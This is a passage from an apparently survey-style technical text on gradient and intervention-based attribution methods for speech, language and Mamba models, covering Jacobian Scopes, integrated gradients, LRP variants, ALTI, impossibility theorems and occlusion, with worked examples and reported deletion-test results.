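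Rescaling also changes what the map measures. A scaled score estimates how far the input's usual variation moves the prediction, so an input that never varies gets zero even if removing it would ruin the output. Many language models start every text with the same marker, which would get zero for this reason. Language models also have no obvious scale to use, since a token's embedding jumps from one word's vector to another's instead of varying gradually. Rescaling therefore works well for measurements in a time series but poorly for text.

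### Effective context in speech models

Graves looked at individual outputs, while Meng and colleagues averaged over whole data sets in 2025 to find how much context speech models use. They combined the Frobenius norms of the Jacobian blocks into an influence profile, a normalised curve of influence by distance that covered five seconds on either side of each moment.

The first tests used tasks for which the right order of profile widths is fairly obvious. A six-layer transformer was trained separately to track the pitch of a voice, classify phones (individual speech sounds) and classify words. The pitch model had the narrowest profile, the phone model a wider one and the word model the widest. Since the architecture and speech data were the same each time, the differences reflect what the models had learned to do.

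HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM are 12-layer models that learn from unlabelled speech by predicting hidden stretches of it. In all three, the share of influence from outside the central moment grew from layer 1 to about layer 7 and then levelled off, staying below that of the small phone classifier. An untrained transformer had a narrower profile, so training accounts for much of the width. Layers with more influence from context generally gave lower error rates when a simple classifier predicted phones or words from them, although the last two layers of wav2vec 2.0 were exceptions.

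These curves taper off gradually, so they don't give a definite context length. To measure it, Meng and colleagues limited HuBERT's input to a window around each moment. The phone error rate stopped changing noticeably once the window was two seconds long in total, and the internal vectors stopped changing once it was four. They concluded that HuBERT uses about two seconds on either side, in recordings that averaged 7.8 seconds.

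If HuBERT barely uses distant sound, it should work on live speech, where most of the future is missing. Without retraining, its phone error rate rose from 11.9 to 12.5 percent when it had all of the past but only 0.4 seconds of the future, and to 13.7 percent when the past was also cut to two seconds.

Here the gradient and actual removal both indicate that the context is short. But this agreement is between averages over many recordings, and an average can be right even when many individual entries are wrong.

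### Three ways to project a language model's Jacobian

For language models, the most developed version of direct reading is Jacobian Scopes, published by Liu and colleagues in 2026. They differentiate y(t), the final internal vector from which the model computes its logits, and define the influence of input s as

$$\text{Influence}(s) = \|v^\top J(t,s)\|,$$

where v is a direction in the space of y(t). Each direction stands for one property of the prediction, and they propose three.

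**Semantic Scope** uses the target token's row of the output matrix W, so the influence is the length of the gradient of that token's logit. In one example, where the small language model LLaMA-3.2 predicted a person's politics, "Columbia" had the most influence on "liberal" and "the South" had the most on "conservative". Like Graves's slices, Semantic Scope maps a single raw logit and has the same weakness.

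**Fisher Scope** concerns the whole distribution over possible next tokens. The usual measure of the difference between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. It is at its minimum when the input hasn't changed, so its slope there is zero for every input and a map of that slope would be blank. The curvature is not zero, and for a small change δ in input s,

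$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top J^\top F J\,\delta, \qquad F = W^\top\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right)W.$$

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the probabilities p respond when y(t) moves in each direction. Fisher Scope sets v to the principal eigenvector of F, the direction of strongest response.

In the two-token example from the previous section, y(t) is the pair of logits, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The principal Fisher direction is then (1, −1)/√2, the difference between the logits. Token A's gradients of (3, 4) and (0, 12) combine to (3, −8)/√2, with length 6.0, and token B's give (6, 8)/√2, with length 7.1. With only two candidates, Fisher Scope is therefore a contrastive score up to a constant. With a full vocabulary, it finds the most important contrast without anyone having to choose a foil. Adding the same amount to every logit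 doesn't change the score.

Keeping one direction out of thousands loses information. On passages from LAMBADA, a test in which models predict the last word of a story, the principal direction accounted for about 37 percent of the total sensitivity on average. But using up to 256 directions improved the deletion scores only slightly and took up to 256 times as many backward passes.

**Temperature Scope** measures the model's confidence. The logits are W y(t), so lengthening y(t) without changing its direction multiplies them all by the same factor and makes the distribution more sharply peaked. Liu and colleagues call the length of y(t) the effective inverse temperature, and take v to be y(t) scaled to length 1. If the predicted values form a bell curve, its variance is inversely proportional to this length. For ordinary text, increasing the length lowers the entropy as long as the direction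 stays fixed.

LLaMA's final normalisation step fixes the length of y(t), then scales each entry by a learned multiplier, so the length can vary only because the multipliers are unequal. A change in the direction of y(t) can also make the model more or less confident, but Temperature Scope leaves out this effect.

### What the maps suggest about forecasting

Temperature Scope suits numerical forecasting, where many neighbouring values are nearly as good as the true one. Liu and colleagues gave comma-separated series of two-digit numbers to LLaMA-3.2 and mapped which earlier numbers affected the model's confidence in the next one.

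One series came from the Lorenz system, a simple model of the atmosphere that swings irregularly between two patterns and never repeats exactly. The most influential inputs were in earlier stretches that resembled the last few values before the forecast. This supports an existing conjecture that language models forecast by finding the best match in the past and copying what came next. The maps looked similar when the Lorenz system began from a different starting point, and when the series came from the logistic map, another chaotic system.

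For Brownian motion, a random walk with no recurring patterns to copy, the influence was concentrated in the later part of the series. Liu and colleagues suggest that the walk drifts so far from its early values that the model stops treating them as relevant. They tested this by adding a steady drift to the same Lorenz series, and the influence of the early part fell. Individual random walks also had irregular peaks in influence. In one walk, a sudden drop around position 100 was influential when a similar drop occurred just before the forecast at position 360. The model may therefore have been matching a pattern that arose by chance.

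These patterns support reading the gradient directly, since they would have been hard to guess from the forecasts alone. But the evidence is a handful of plots, and Liu and colleagues don't report the obvious next experiment for these series, which is to alter the matching stretch and see whether the forecast changes. The results also depend heavily on the choice of direction. For the same Lorenz series, Semantic Scope highlighted only the inputs that affected one exact value, and Fisher Scope showed weak influence from the early numbers, perhaps because it also counts all the tokens that aren't numbers.

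### Deletion results on six models

Liu and colleagues evaluated the Scopes quantitatively with deletion tests on 1,000 passages from LAMBADA and 1,000 from German-to-English translations of TED talks. They compared the Scopes with random deletion, input times gradient, and integrated gradients along a 20-point path from an all-zero input. The table gives the AOPC for the best baseline and the best Scope in each setting, and more negative values are better.

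| Model | LAMBADA: random | Best baseline | Best Scope | Translation: random | Best baseline | Best Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | −0.26 | −1.28 | −1.32 | −0.30 | −1.04 | −1.09 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | −0.23 | −1.12 | −1.17 | −0.19 | −0.77 | −0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −0.35 | −1.72 | −1.86 | −0.25 | −1.36 | −1.38 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.29 | −1.39 | −1.55 | −0.20 | −1.12 | −1.20 |
| Gemma-3 1B | −0.42 | −1.56 | −1.67 | −0.41 | −1.36 | −1.39 |
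| Gemma-3 4B | −0.29 | −1.70 | −1.81 | −0.18 | −1.34 | −1.20 |

The best Scope won significantly in 10 of the 12 settings. On translation, the result was inconclusive for Qwen2.5 1.5B, and integrated gradients clearly won for Gemma-3 4B.

Liu and colleagues compared the best of three Scopes with the best of two serious baselines, and chose both from the same results they then tested. The extra candidate gives the Scopes a slight advantage, but it doesn't explain the result, because Fisher Scope alone has a better average than both baselines in 11 of the 12 settings.

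Most of the margins are small. For LLaMA-3.2 1B on LAMBADA, the best Scope beats input times gradient by 0.04, while both beat random deletion by more than 1, so every gradient method finds tokens that matter. Semantic Scope, the plain gradient length for one logit, beats the best baseline in only half of the settings. Much of the Scopes' advantage therefore comes from choosing a better property of the output to differentiate. Liu and colleagues were surprised that Fisher and Temperature Scope did so well, since neither uses the correct next token and the test measures that token's probability.

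Liu and colleagues suggest that the Gemma exception may be due to the model's architecture, which mixes layers that see only nearby tokens with layers that see the whole text. But Fisher Scope scored best on Gemma-3 1B, which comes from the same family. Another possible explanation is that replacing deleted tokens with zeros favored integrated gradients, which had used an all-zero input as its starting point. When Liu and colleagues used a padding token instead of zeros, a Scope had the best or joint best average in all 12 settings, including the exception. The padding test was weak for Gemma-3 1B, though, because every method scored only slightly better than random deletion. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that deletion scores can also improve simply because the damaged text keeps more information.

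Not everyone finds the plain gradient better. *GrAInS* (2025), a paper on steering language models and vision-language models while they run, compared plain gradients, a noise-averaged version and integrated gradients, and found integrated gradients the most reliable. Liu and colleagues' own results are mixed. With the same target logit, the plain gradient beats integrated gradients in seven settings and loses in five, including all four with Qwen models. However, it takes about a twentieth of the computation that integrated gradients need.

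### Different models give similar maps

A gradient map might be an accident of one training run, in which case it would reveal little about how the text determines the prediction. Maiorca and colleagues addressed this in October 2026 by adding up the columns of the map. They define the per-token marginal influence of input s as

$$j_s = \frac{\sum_{t \ge s} \|J(t,s)\|_F}{\sum_{s',t} \|J(t,s')\|_F},$$

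which is the token's share of all the influence in the document. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) uses a similar sum of Jacobian norms for a state space model. As that paper notes, an early input may have little influence on any one distant output, but it has many later outputs to influence. Column sums therefore partly reflect position. Maiorca and colleagues compared tokens by rank after removing the average trend with position.

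In the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, a token's marginal influence correlates with the attention it receives. The attention measure averages over all later positions, weights each head's attention by the size of the vector that the head passes on, and adds up the heads. Its rank correlation with marginal influence averaged 0.635 over 85 documents. Without the weights, the correlation fell to 0.534. When the two measures came from different documents, it was 0.022.

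The link makes sense for a single attention layer. With the attention weights held fixed, each head contributes its attention weight times a fixed matrix to the Jacobian block. The attention total sums the sizes of these contributions, while the Jacobian norm measures the size of their sum. The two are similar if the contributions don't cancel much, and in four trained models the norm of the sum was at most 17 percent below what it would be with no systematic cancellation. A correlation of 0.635 still leaves a lot unexplained, as you'd expect when the Jacobian also includes multi-step paths and changes in the attention weights.

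The Jacobian also works for models that have no attention weights to plot. Maiorca and colleagues computed the marginal influence in four Mamba models, a type of state space model, and compared it with the average attention profile of 67 other models. The correlations were between 0.42 and 0.47, compared with 0.50 for the marginal influence in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The shared pattern therefore doesn't depend on the attention mechanism.

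The 16 language models agreed by gradient length, with a correlation of 0.772. This is partly because most of them come from two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. Leaving a model's own family out of the consensus lowered the correlation to 0.677. When the documents differed, the correlation was about 0.03, so the agreement depends on the text.

### Why similar predictors should have similar gradients

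Two models can make almost the same predictions and still have very different slopes. For example, adding 0.001 sin(1000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.001 but changes its slope by as much as 1. Maiorca and colleagues prove that if both models are smooth enough, similar predictions guarantee similar slopes.

Smooth here means that moving one input embedding by a distance r changes any Jacobian block by at most M × r, for all r below some radius R. Suppose also that the two models' logits differ by at most δ, both at the original text and after any such move. To compare their slopes in some direction, take a step of length r and see how much each model's output changes. The two changes differ by at most 2δ, since the outputs can differ by δ at each end. Curvature adds an error of at most Mr²/2 for each model. Dividing by r, the slopes differ by at most

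$$\eta = \min_{r}\left(\frac{2\delta}{r} + Mr\right).$$

If δ = 0.01 and M = 2, the best step is 0.1 and the slopes differ by at most 0.4. Bringing the predictions 100 times closer makes the bound on the slopes ten times tighter. In the sine example M is at least 1,000, so the bound is too loose to rule out the difference in slope.

To get from slopes to marginal influence, the theorem needs two more assumptions. Every prediction must depend on the latest token by at least some minimum amount, set by a constant c, or dividing by the total influence could magnify small differences. The influence from k or more tokens back must also fall below a limit ψ(k) that shrinks towards zero as k grows. The total difference between the two models' influence profiles is then at most

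$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{c}}\,\min_{k}\left(k\eta + 2\psi(k)\right),$$

whatever the length of the text or the size of the embeddings.

The theorem gives good reason to doubt that gradients are arbitrary, but its conditions are demanding. The models must agree at embeddings between real words, which ordinary training never tests, and the proof assumes that both models have the same input embeddings, whereas real models learn their own. The bound is also probably loose. Two profiles can never differ by more than 2, so a bound above 2 is uninformative. Because the measured influence falls slowly with distance, a useful bound would need k in the hundreds and therefore a tiny η. Maiorca and colleagues checked that the assumptions are plausible on sampled inputs, but did not calculate the bound for real models.

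The experiments fit the theorem's main prediction. Among 26 pairs of models that share a tokenizer, pairs with more similar logits tended to have more similar influence profiles. The rank correlation between logit gap and profile agreement was −0.88.

None of this shows that the gradient predicts the effect of replacing or removing a token. Two models can both be flat around the same input, so that both gradients are zero, and still both change their predictions when that input is deleted. The proof does show that the gradient's estimate for a step of length r is off by at most Mr²/2. With a slope of 0.5 and M = 1, a step of 0.1 changes the output by between 0.045 and 0.055, but a step of 1 could change it by between 0 and 1. Replacing a word moves its embedding to another word's vector, but Maiorca and colleagues measured smoothness only for small steps in random directions.

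## The case for correcting the gradient

Researchers who correct the gradient accept that backpropagation computes the right quantities to start from, but they argue that a derivative at one point doesn't measure an input's contribution. A contribution is a share of some total, such as the output or its change from a reference point. Unless the model is linear, the derivatives generally don't add up to either total, even after we multiply each one by its input's value.

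Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, turned this objection into a requirement called sensitivity. If an input differs in only one feature from a neutral reference input, the baseline, and the model's outputs for the two differ, that feature must get a non-zero score, because nothing else can explain the difference. The gradient does not meet this requirement. In one of their examples, the function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output is 1 higher than at x = 0.

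### Adding up gradients along a path

Integrated gradients fix this by collecting the gradient all the way from the baseline to the input. Let F be the output number of interest, x the input and x′ the baseline. Move between them in a straight line, and let φ(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output after a fraction α of the journey. By the chain rule,

$$\varphi'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big).$$

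The integral of φ′ from 0 to 1 is φ(1) − φ(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives

$$F(x) - F(x') = \sum_i \underbrace{(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha}_{\text{score of input } i}.$$

This proves that the scores sum to the change in the output, a property called completeness. Completeness still holds if F has kinks, as long as the path crosses them only at isolated points. We score a token by adding up the scores of the entries in its embedding.

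The function y = min(1, x₁ + x₂) is capped at 1. At the point (1, 1) the sum is 2, so both slopes are zero and a saliency map is blank. On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both inputs equal α and their sum is 2α. Each slope is 1 until α reaches one half and 0 after that, so integrating it along the path gives each input a score of 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, which is the increase in the output along the path.

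Removing either input alone also changes nothing here, because the other is enough to reach the cap. The zero gradient therefore matches the effect of removing one input, and the scores of 0.5 split the effect of removing both.

In practice, a program approximates the integral by averaging over points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5 percent of the true change, though a recurrent translation system needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking the total each time. In the capped example, 20 evenly spaced points can give 0.45 for each input if one of them lands on the kink, and the total of 0.9 shows that the approximation is too coarse.

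### The path decides who gets the credit

Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how to divide it among the inputs. If we raise x₁ from 0 to 1 first and x₂ afterwards, x₁ gets a score of 1 and x₂ gets 0. Any path from the baseline to the input gives complete scores. The straight path also preserves symmetry, the equal treatment of inputs with interchangeable roles, but *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that a bent path may not.

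Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint payoff among players, also preserve symmetry. An input's Shapley value is the change in output when that input is switched on, averaged over every order of switching on the inputs. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), integrated gradients assign the whole output to x₁, the smaller input, while Shapley values give each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

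They also argued that path methods are the only ones that satisfy a short list of reasonable requirements, including completeness, but other researchers later found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) uses different lists of requirements to single out integrated gradients. One added requirement is that no input may get a negative score if the function never decreases on the way from the baseline to the input. The case for choosing integrated gradients therefore depends on how compelling the requirements are.

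### Choosing a baseline for text

The choice of baseline changes the scores even in a linear model. The two-lag predictor y(4) = 1.2 x(4) − 0.5 x(3) forecasts 2.6 when x(3) = 2 and x(4) = 3. With a baseline of zero, x(4) scores 3.6 and x(3) scores −1.0. If the baseline is a constant series of 2s, the scores are 1.2 and 0, because x(3) equals its baseline value. Both sets of scores are correct, but the first explains why the forecast differs from 0, and the second explains why it differs from 1.4, the predictor's output at the second baseline.

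A black image is a fairly natural reference for a photograph, but text has no obvious equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues use all-zero embeddings, which don't correspond to any word, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. Other researchers repeat a mask token. Models such as BERT, which read a whole text at once, are trained with this token, but an autoregressive model may not have been.

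The points between the baseline and the input are also artificial. Halfway from zero to the embedding of "dog", the model receives a vector that never occurred in training, and its gradient there may be a poor guide to how it handles text. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replace the straight path with one that passes close to the embeddings of real words. This makes the individual gradients easier to trust, but the method still requires a choice of baseline, and the choice of path now affects how credit is divided among the inputs.

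### Why normalisation can blank out a token

Input times gradient fails in a different way when a model normalises its inputs. Suppose a function doesn't change when we multiply its input by any positive number c, so F(cx) = F(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives

$$x \cdot \nabla F(x) = 0.$$

Input times gradient is therefore exactly zero, however much the output depends on x. For example, F(x) = x₁/‖x‖ equals 0.6 at x = (3, 4). The gradient there is (0.128, −0.096), and its dot product with the input is 0.384 − 0.384 = 0. The gradient's length is 0.16, so a map of gradient norms would still show the token.

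A predictor that reads a single token only through a normalisation layer is a function of this kind. The token scores zero even though nothing else can affect the output. If there are several tokens and each passes through its own normalisation, every score is zero for the same reason.

Real normalisation layers add a small constant ε to the variance before taking the square root, so the cancellation isn't quite complete. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) shows that the share of the score that survives one such layer is ε/(ε + variance), or about one part in a million when ε = 10⁻⁶ and the variance is 1. Residual connections carry the original vector around the layer, so maps of real transformers aren't blank. But for a small transformer that classified handwritten digits, the sum of the scores was almost anticorrelated with the output it should have equalled.

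Integrated gradients from a zero baseline are complete in theory, meaning that they sum to the total change in output, but a numerical approximation can miss most of that change. In the one-token predictor, shrinking the embedding to 1 percent of its length preserves more than 99 percent of the output, so nearly all the change happens in the first hundredth of the path. Averaging the gradient over 100 evenly spaced points recovers only about 1 percent of the change. Comparing the sum of the attributions with the actual change in output would reveal the error.

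### Freezing parts of a transformer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) changes the backward pass so that it distributes the output score back through the layers, and each layer is meant to pass on exactly as much as it received. In a linear layer, each input gets a share proportional to its contribution to the sum. Ali and colleagues show that input times gradient follows the same scheme except in layers that fail to preserve the total, which in transformers are the attention heads and the normalisation layers.

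Their remedy is to treat the attention weights and the normalisation factors as constants during the backward pass. For one attention head with a residual connection, the calculation at position t is

$$z(t) = x(t) + \sum_{s \le t} p(t,s)\,V\,\frac{x(s)}{r(s)},$$

where p(t,s) is the attention weight, V is a fixed matrix, and r(s) is the number by which normalisation divides x(s). Both p and r depend on the inputs. If we hold them at their current values, z(t) is a plain sum with one term for each earlier token and two for token t. To explain the number q = w·z(t), the scores are

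$$R(s) = \frac{p(t,s)}{r(s)}\; w \cdot V x(s) \quad (s < t), \qquad R(t) = w \cdot x(t) + \frac{p(t,t)}{r(t)}\; w \cdot V x(t),$$

and they add up to q exactly. In code, the change is one "detach" command on each frozen quantity, which stops the gradient there, followed by ordinary input times gradient.

Ali and colleagues tested this by starting with a text of unknown-word markers, restoring the highest-scoring words first, and measuring how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. Freezing both attention and the normalisation factors did best on all nine of their data sets, and most of the gain came from freezing the normalisation factors. On SST-2, a set of short movie reviews, the area under the curve was 0.847 for input times gradient, 0.855 with frozen attention, 0.907 with frozen normalisation, and 0.908 with both. On longer reviews, freezing attention alone made the result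 slightly worse.

### What frozen attention hides

An attention head computes a weight for each token, then adds up the tokens' values in proportion to those weights. Freezing the attention weights credits tokens for their values but not for their effect on the weights. Suppose token A has key 1 and value 2, token B has key −1 and value −2, and a third token supplies the query, which determines how attention is split between A and B. The query is multiplied by each key, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into weights. With a query of 0.549, the weights are 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, so the output is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.

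| | Token A | Token B | Query | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Input times gradient** | 1.91 | −0.09 | 0.82 | 2.65 |
| **Frozen attention weights** | 1.50 | −0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| **AttnLRP** | 0.85 | −0.15 | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| **Fall in output when the token's numbers are set to zero** | 1.73 | −0.27 | 1.00 | – |

Setting the query to zero makes the weights equal and reduces the output to zero, and reversing the query's sign changes the output to −1. But frozen attention gives the query a score of zero. Input times gradient comes closest to the real effects in this case, although its scores add up to more than twice the output. Scores that add up to the output are therefore not necessarily accurate individually.

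*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) introduces the method in the third row, which assigns some credit to the choice. It treats the normalisation factors as constants but propagates the score through the attention weights. When two quantities are multiplied, each gets half of the score. The method approximates the softmax with a linear function plus a constant term, because the softmax produces equal weights even when all its inputs are zero, and that part of the output can't be attributed to any token. The constant term accounts for the 0.09 missing from the total in the table.

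Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods on next-word prediction with LLaMA 2-7B. They removed tokens from each end of the ranking and measured the area between the two curves, where a larger area is better. AttnLRP scored 10.93, frozen attention 7.85, and input times gradient 0.18, with integrated gradients in between. On question answering with Mixtral 8x7B, AttnLRP's top token lay in the annotated answer 96 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for frozen attention. This test assumes the model relies only on the annotated passage.

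*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) later reported a different result. The study hid one token at a time from BERT and correlated the change in its output with each method's scores. On SST-2's parent data set of movie reviews, the correlation was 0.52 for frozen attention and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews the two were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25, and integrated gradients were close to zero on both data sets. The gain from freezing came mainly from the middle and later layers. Freezing may help because removing a token can shift the attention weights so much that a linear approximation of the softmax estimates the shift badly, and using a bad estimate can be worse than treating the weights as fixed.

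The choice may still matter on other tasks. The sentiment of a review depends largely on the words themselves, which frozen attention captures well. But when a model looks up a name from a distant sentence, the token that directs attention to the name may matter just as much as the name. Comparing published results also takes care, because "LRP" can refer to different calculations. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early implementations of Ali and colleagues' method applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks, leaving out the feed-forward blocks between them.

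### The same correction for Mamba

In selective state space models such as Mamba, the input-dependent parameters play much the same role as attention weights. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, freeze those parameters at each step:

$$h(t) = [A(t)]\,h(t-1) + [B(t)]\,x(t), \qquad y(t) = [C(t)]\,h(t),$$

with square brackets around everything that the backward pass treats as constant. The contribution of input s to the output of this component is then C(t) A(t) ⋯ A(s+1) B(s) x(s), as in a state space model with fixed matrices.

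MambaLRP also corrects the gradient in two other parts of Mamba. The activation function multiplies x by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on x, and MambaLRP treats this factor as constant. A gate multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, which makes input times gradient count the output twice. For example, if y = x·x and x = 3, the output is 9 but input times gradient is 3 × 6 = 18. Treating half of the product as constant brings the score back to 9.

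In removal tests on SST-2 with a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model, MambaLRP scored 1.157, while input times gradient scored −0.043, no better than a random order. Of MambaLRP's three rules, the state space rule matters most. Leaving it out lowered the score on a smaller Mamba model from 1.978 to 0.577, while leaving out either of the others lowered it only slightly.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used the method to see how far back in a text Mamba uses information. They gave the smallest model 127 texts of up to 8,192 tokens, had it generate ten more tokens for each, and recorded the ten most relevant input tokens for each prediction. Most were among the last few tokens, but some were spread throughout the text. When the model gave 1972 as the release date of an album, the relevant tokens included earlier dates. The method freezes the parameters that control what Mamba keeps in memory,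 so, as with frozen attention, the scores leave out a token's effect on whether the model keeps or discards other information.

### The detached Jacobian

If we freeze every input-dependent factor in a language model, what remains is a linear map. Golden, in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, a 2025 workshop paper, did this for Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The method applies when the linear layers have no added constants and every other operation has the form A(x)·x, with a matrix A(x) that depends on the input. Attention, normalisation and the usual activation functions can all take this form. Freezing each A(x) and differentiating gives the detached Jacobian J⁺, which satisfies

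$$y(t) = \sum_{s \le t} J^{+}(t,s)\,x(s).$$

Here y(t) is the model's final internal vector. In double precision, the relative error of the reconstruction was below 10⁻¹³, which is close to rounding error. Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the same inputs gave a result far from the output.

The near-perfect match follows from the algebra, so it does not show that J⁺ describes the model better. For example, if we write x² as [x]·x and freeze the bracket at x = 3, the frozen slope is 3, and 3 × 3 = 9 reproduces the output exactly. But the true slope is 6. If x rises to 3.1, the output becomes 9.61. The ordinary derivative predicts 9.6, and the frozen map predicts 9.3.

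The frozen factors also change with the input, and J⁺ omits the effect of that change. J⁺ isn't unique either. We can write a product x₁x₂ as [x₁]x₂ or x₁[x₂], and both versions reproduce the output exactly, but each gives all the credit to a different input. Golden states that the map holds only at the exact input and that J⁺ can be extremely different a short distance away. Golden argues that the space between token embeddings matters less because a model only receives the embeddings of real tokens, but replacing one word with another also changes the input and requires a new J⁺.

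The detached Jacobian is more useful for describing a single computation. Golden found that a few directions account for most of each block, and that these often correspond to recognisable words. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", the words included "bridge", "highway" and "exit". Golden also took the matrix for "The Golden Gate" from a middle layer and mixed its output into the processing of other prompts, which made three models mention the Golden Gate Bridge. This pilot suggests that the matrix carries the concept, but it doesn't test whether the scores for individual tokens are right.

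### ALTI, a correction without gradients

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, drop the derivative altogether. Their method, ALTI, follows the forward pass. With the attention weights and normalisation factors at their actual values, the output y of an attention block is a sum of vectors T(s), one from each token, plus a constant. ALTI scores a token by how close its vector comes to the whole sum:

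$$c(s) = \frac{\max\left(0,\ \|y\|_1 - \|y - T(s)\|_1\right)}{\sum_k \max\left(0,\ \|y\|_1 - \|y - T(k)\|_1\right)}.$$

The double bars with a subscript 1 denote the sum of the absolute values of the entries. A few large entries dominate this sum less than they would an ordinary length, where each entry is squared. The scores form a table for each layer, and multiplying the tables gives the influence of each input token on the final vectors.

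In deletion tests on BERT and two related models, ALTI beat gradient norms, input times gradient and integrated gradients with every model on every data set. The differences were small for short sentences but clear for long reviews. These models read the whole text at once to classify it or fill in a masked verb, so the results may not apply to next-token prediction.

ALTI also discards information that a gradient keeps. Suppose two tokens contribute (3, 0) and (−1, 0) to an output y = (2, 0). ALTI gives the first token a share of 1 and the second a share of 0, although the second lowered the output by a third. The calculation omits the feed-forward blocks. Since the scores don't depend on which output we want to explain, ALTI can't show why a model predicted "barking" rather than "crying".

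### Scores that depend on how a program groups its multiplications

A correction that works layer by layer can give different answers for two networks that compute the same function. You et al. show this for AttnLRP with the product x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. AttnLRP splits each product's score equally between its two factors, so the inputs score 6, 6 and 12 if the product is computed as (x₁x₂)x₃, but 12, 6 and 6 if it is computed as x₁(x₂x₃). Integrated gradients from zero give 8 to each input in both cases, because they use only the function's derivatives.

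The effect also appeared in a small trained network. You et al. built an image classifier from attention without the softmax, so that they could regroup its multiplications without changing any output. The AttnLRP scores for the two versions correlated at only 0.79. Integrated gradients agreed perfectly between the versions but predicted the effect of removing single pixels poorly, with a correlation of −0.37.

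### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general limit. Its theorems apply to methods that are both complete and linear, where linear means that the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. Integrated gradients qualify, and so does SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values. If the model could be any member of a moderately rich class, which neural networks easily provide, a person who sees only the scores may be unable to do better than random guessing on questions about the model's behaviour near the current input. Examples include whether the output rises when a feature increases by a certain amount, whether the model relies on a spurious feature, and which change would produce a desired result.

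An example with one input shows why. The functions f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x² are both 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so with a baseline of zero, any complete method must give x = 1 a score of 1 in both. Yet if x rises from 1 to 1.1, f rises to 1.1 and g falls to 0.88. The score depends only on the function's values at the baseline and the input, so it doesn't measure how the output would change if x rose further.

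The theorems don't cover the plain gradient, because it isn't complete. The gradient is 1 for one function and −1 for the other, which gives the right direction for a small enough change in the input. The theorems also don't show that integrated gradients fail for any particular trained model, since they concern the worst case when we know little else about the model. Someone who can run the model can check directly by computing the output at x = 1.1.

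## The case for changing the input and measuring the effect

On the third view, a model uses an input if replacing that input changes the output. This can be tested without derivatives by running the model again with the input replaced, and this view treats gradients as trustworthy only if they predict such changes. Rerunning the model measures the finite effect directly, without assuming that the model is roughly linear. Most of the difficulties come from deciding what to put in the input's place and how many inputs to change at once.

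### Faithful to which changes?

Madsen and colleagues turned this view into a definition in 2026. They call an attribution faithful only relative to a stated family of interventions, which is a set of changes that someone might make to the input or to the model's internal state. Their first condition is agreement. The scores must predict the effect of each change in the family to within a tolerance ξ:

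$$|\Delta \ell - \widehat{\Delta \ell}| \le \xi.$$

Here Δℓ is the measured change in the output token's logit, and the term with the hat is the change predicted from the scores without running the model on the altered input. The second condition is validity, which requires that the model's training covered inputs altered in this way.

Whether gradients or integrated gradients are more faithful depends on which removals count. For the capped function y = min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1), setting one input to zero leaves y at 1, while setting both to zero lowers it to 0. The gradient is zero for each input, which matches the effect of removing one but misses the effect of removing both. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline assign 0.5 to each input, which adds up to the effect of removing both but overstates the effect of removing one.

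Madsen and colleagues argue that gradients fail the agreement condition because ordinary training doesn't encourage the linearity a gradient needs to predict the effect of removing part of the input. Users also can't easily tell how linear a given model is. The argument isn't based on a measurement, and it depends on choosing removal as the intervention, since the gradient meets the condition by definition when the change to the input is small enough.

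The validity condition also leads Madsen and colleagues to reject the usual removal methods, because replacing a word with a zero vector gives an ordinary language model an input unlike anything in its training. Most autoregressive models have no mask marker to use instead, but their own model, Steerling-8B, learned by filling in masked tokens, so masking a token gives it a kind of input it was trained on.

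### Removing and replacing single tokens

The simplest intervention is occlusion, which means blanking out one input, running the model again and recording how much the output changes. Explaining one prediction from 1,000 tokens this way takes 1,000 extra runs, while the gradient takes one backward pass. But a complete map of 1,000 tokens takes about 1,000 passes with either method. Each occlusion run returns the outputs at all positions, so blanking out input s gives the whole of column s, and each backward pass gives a whole row.

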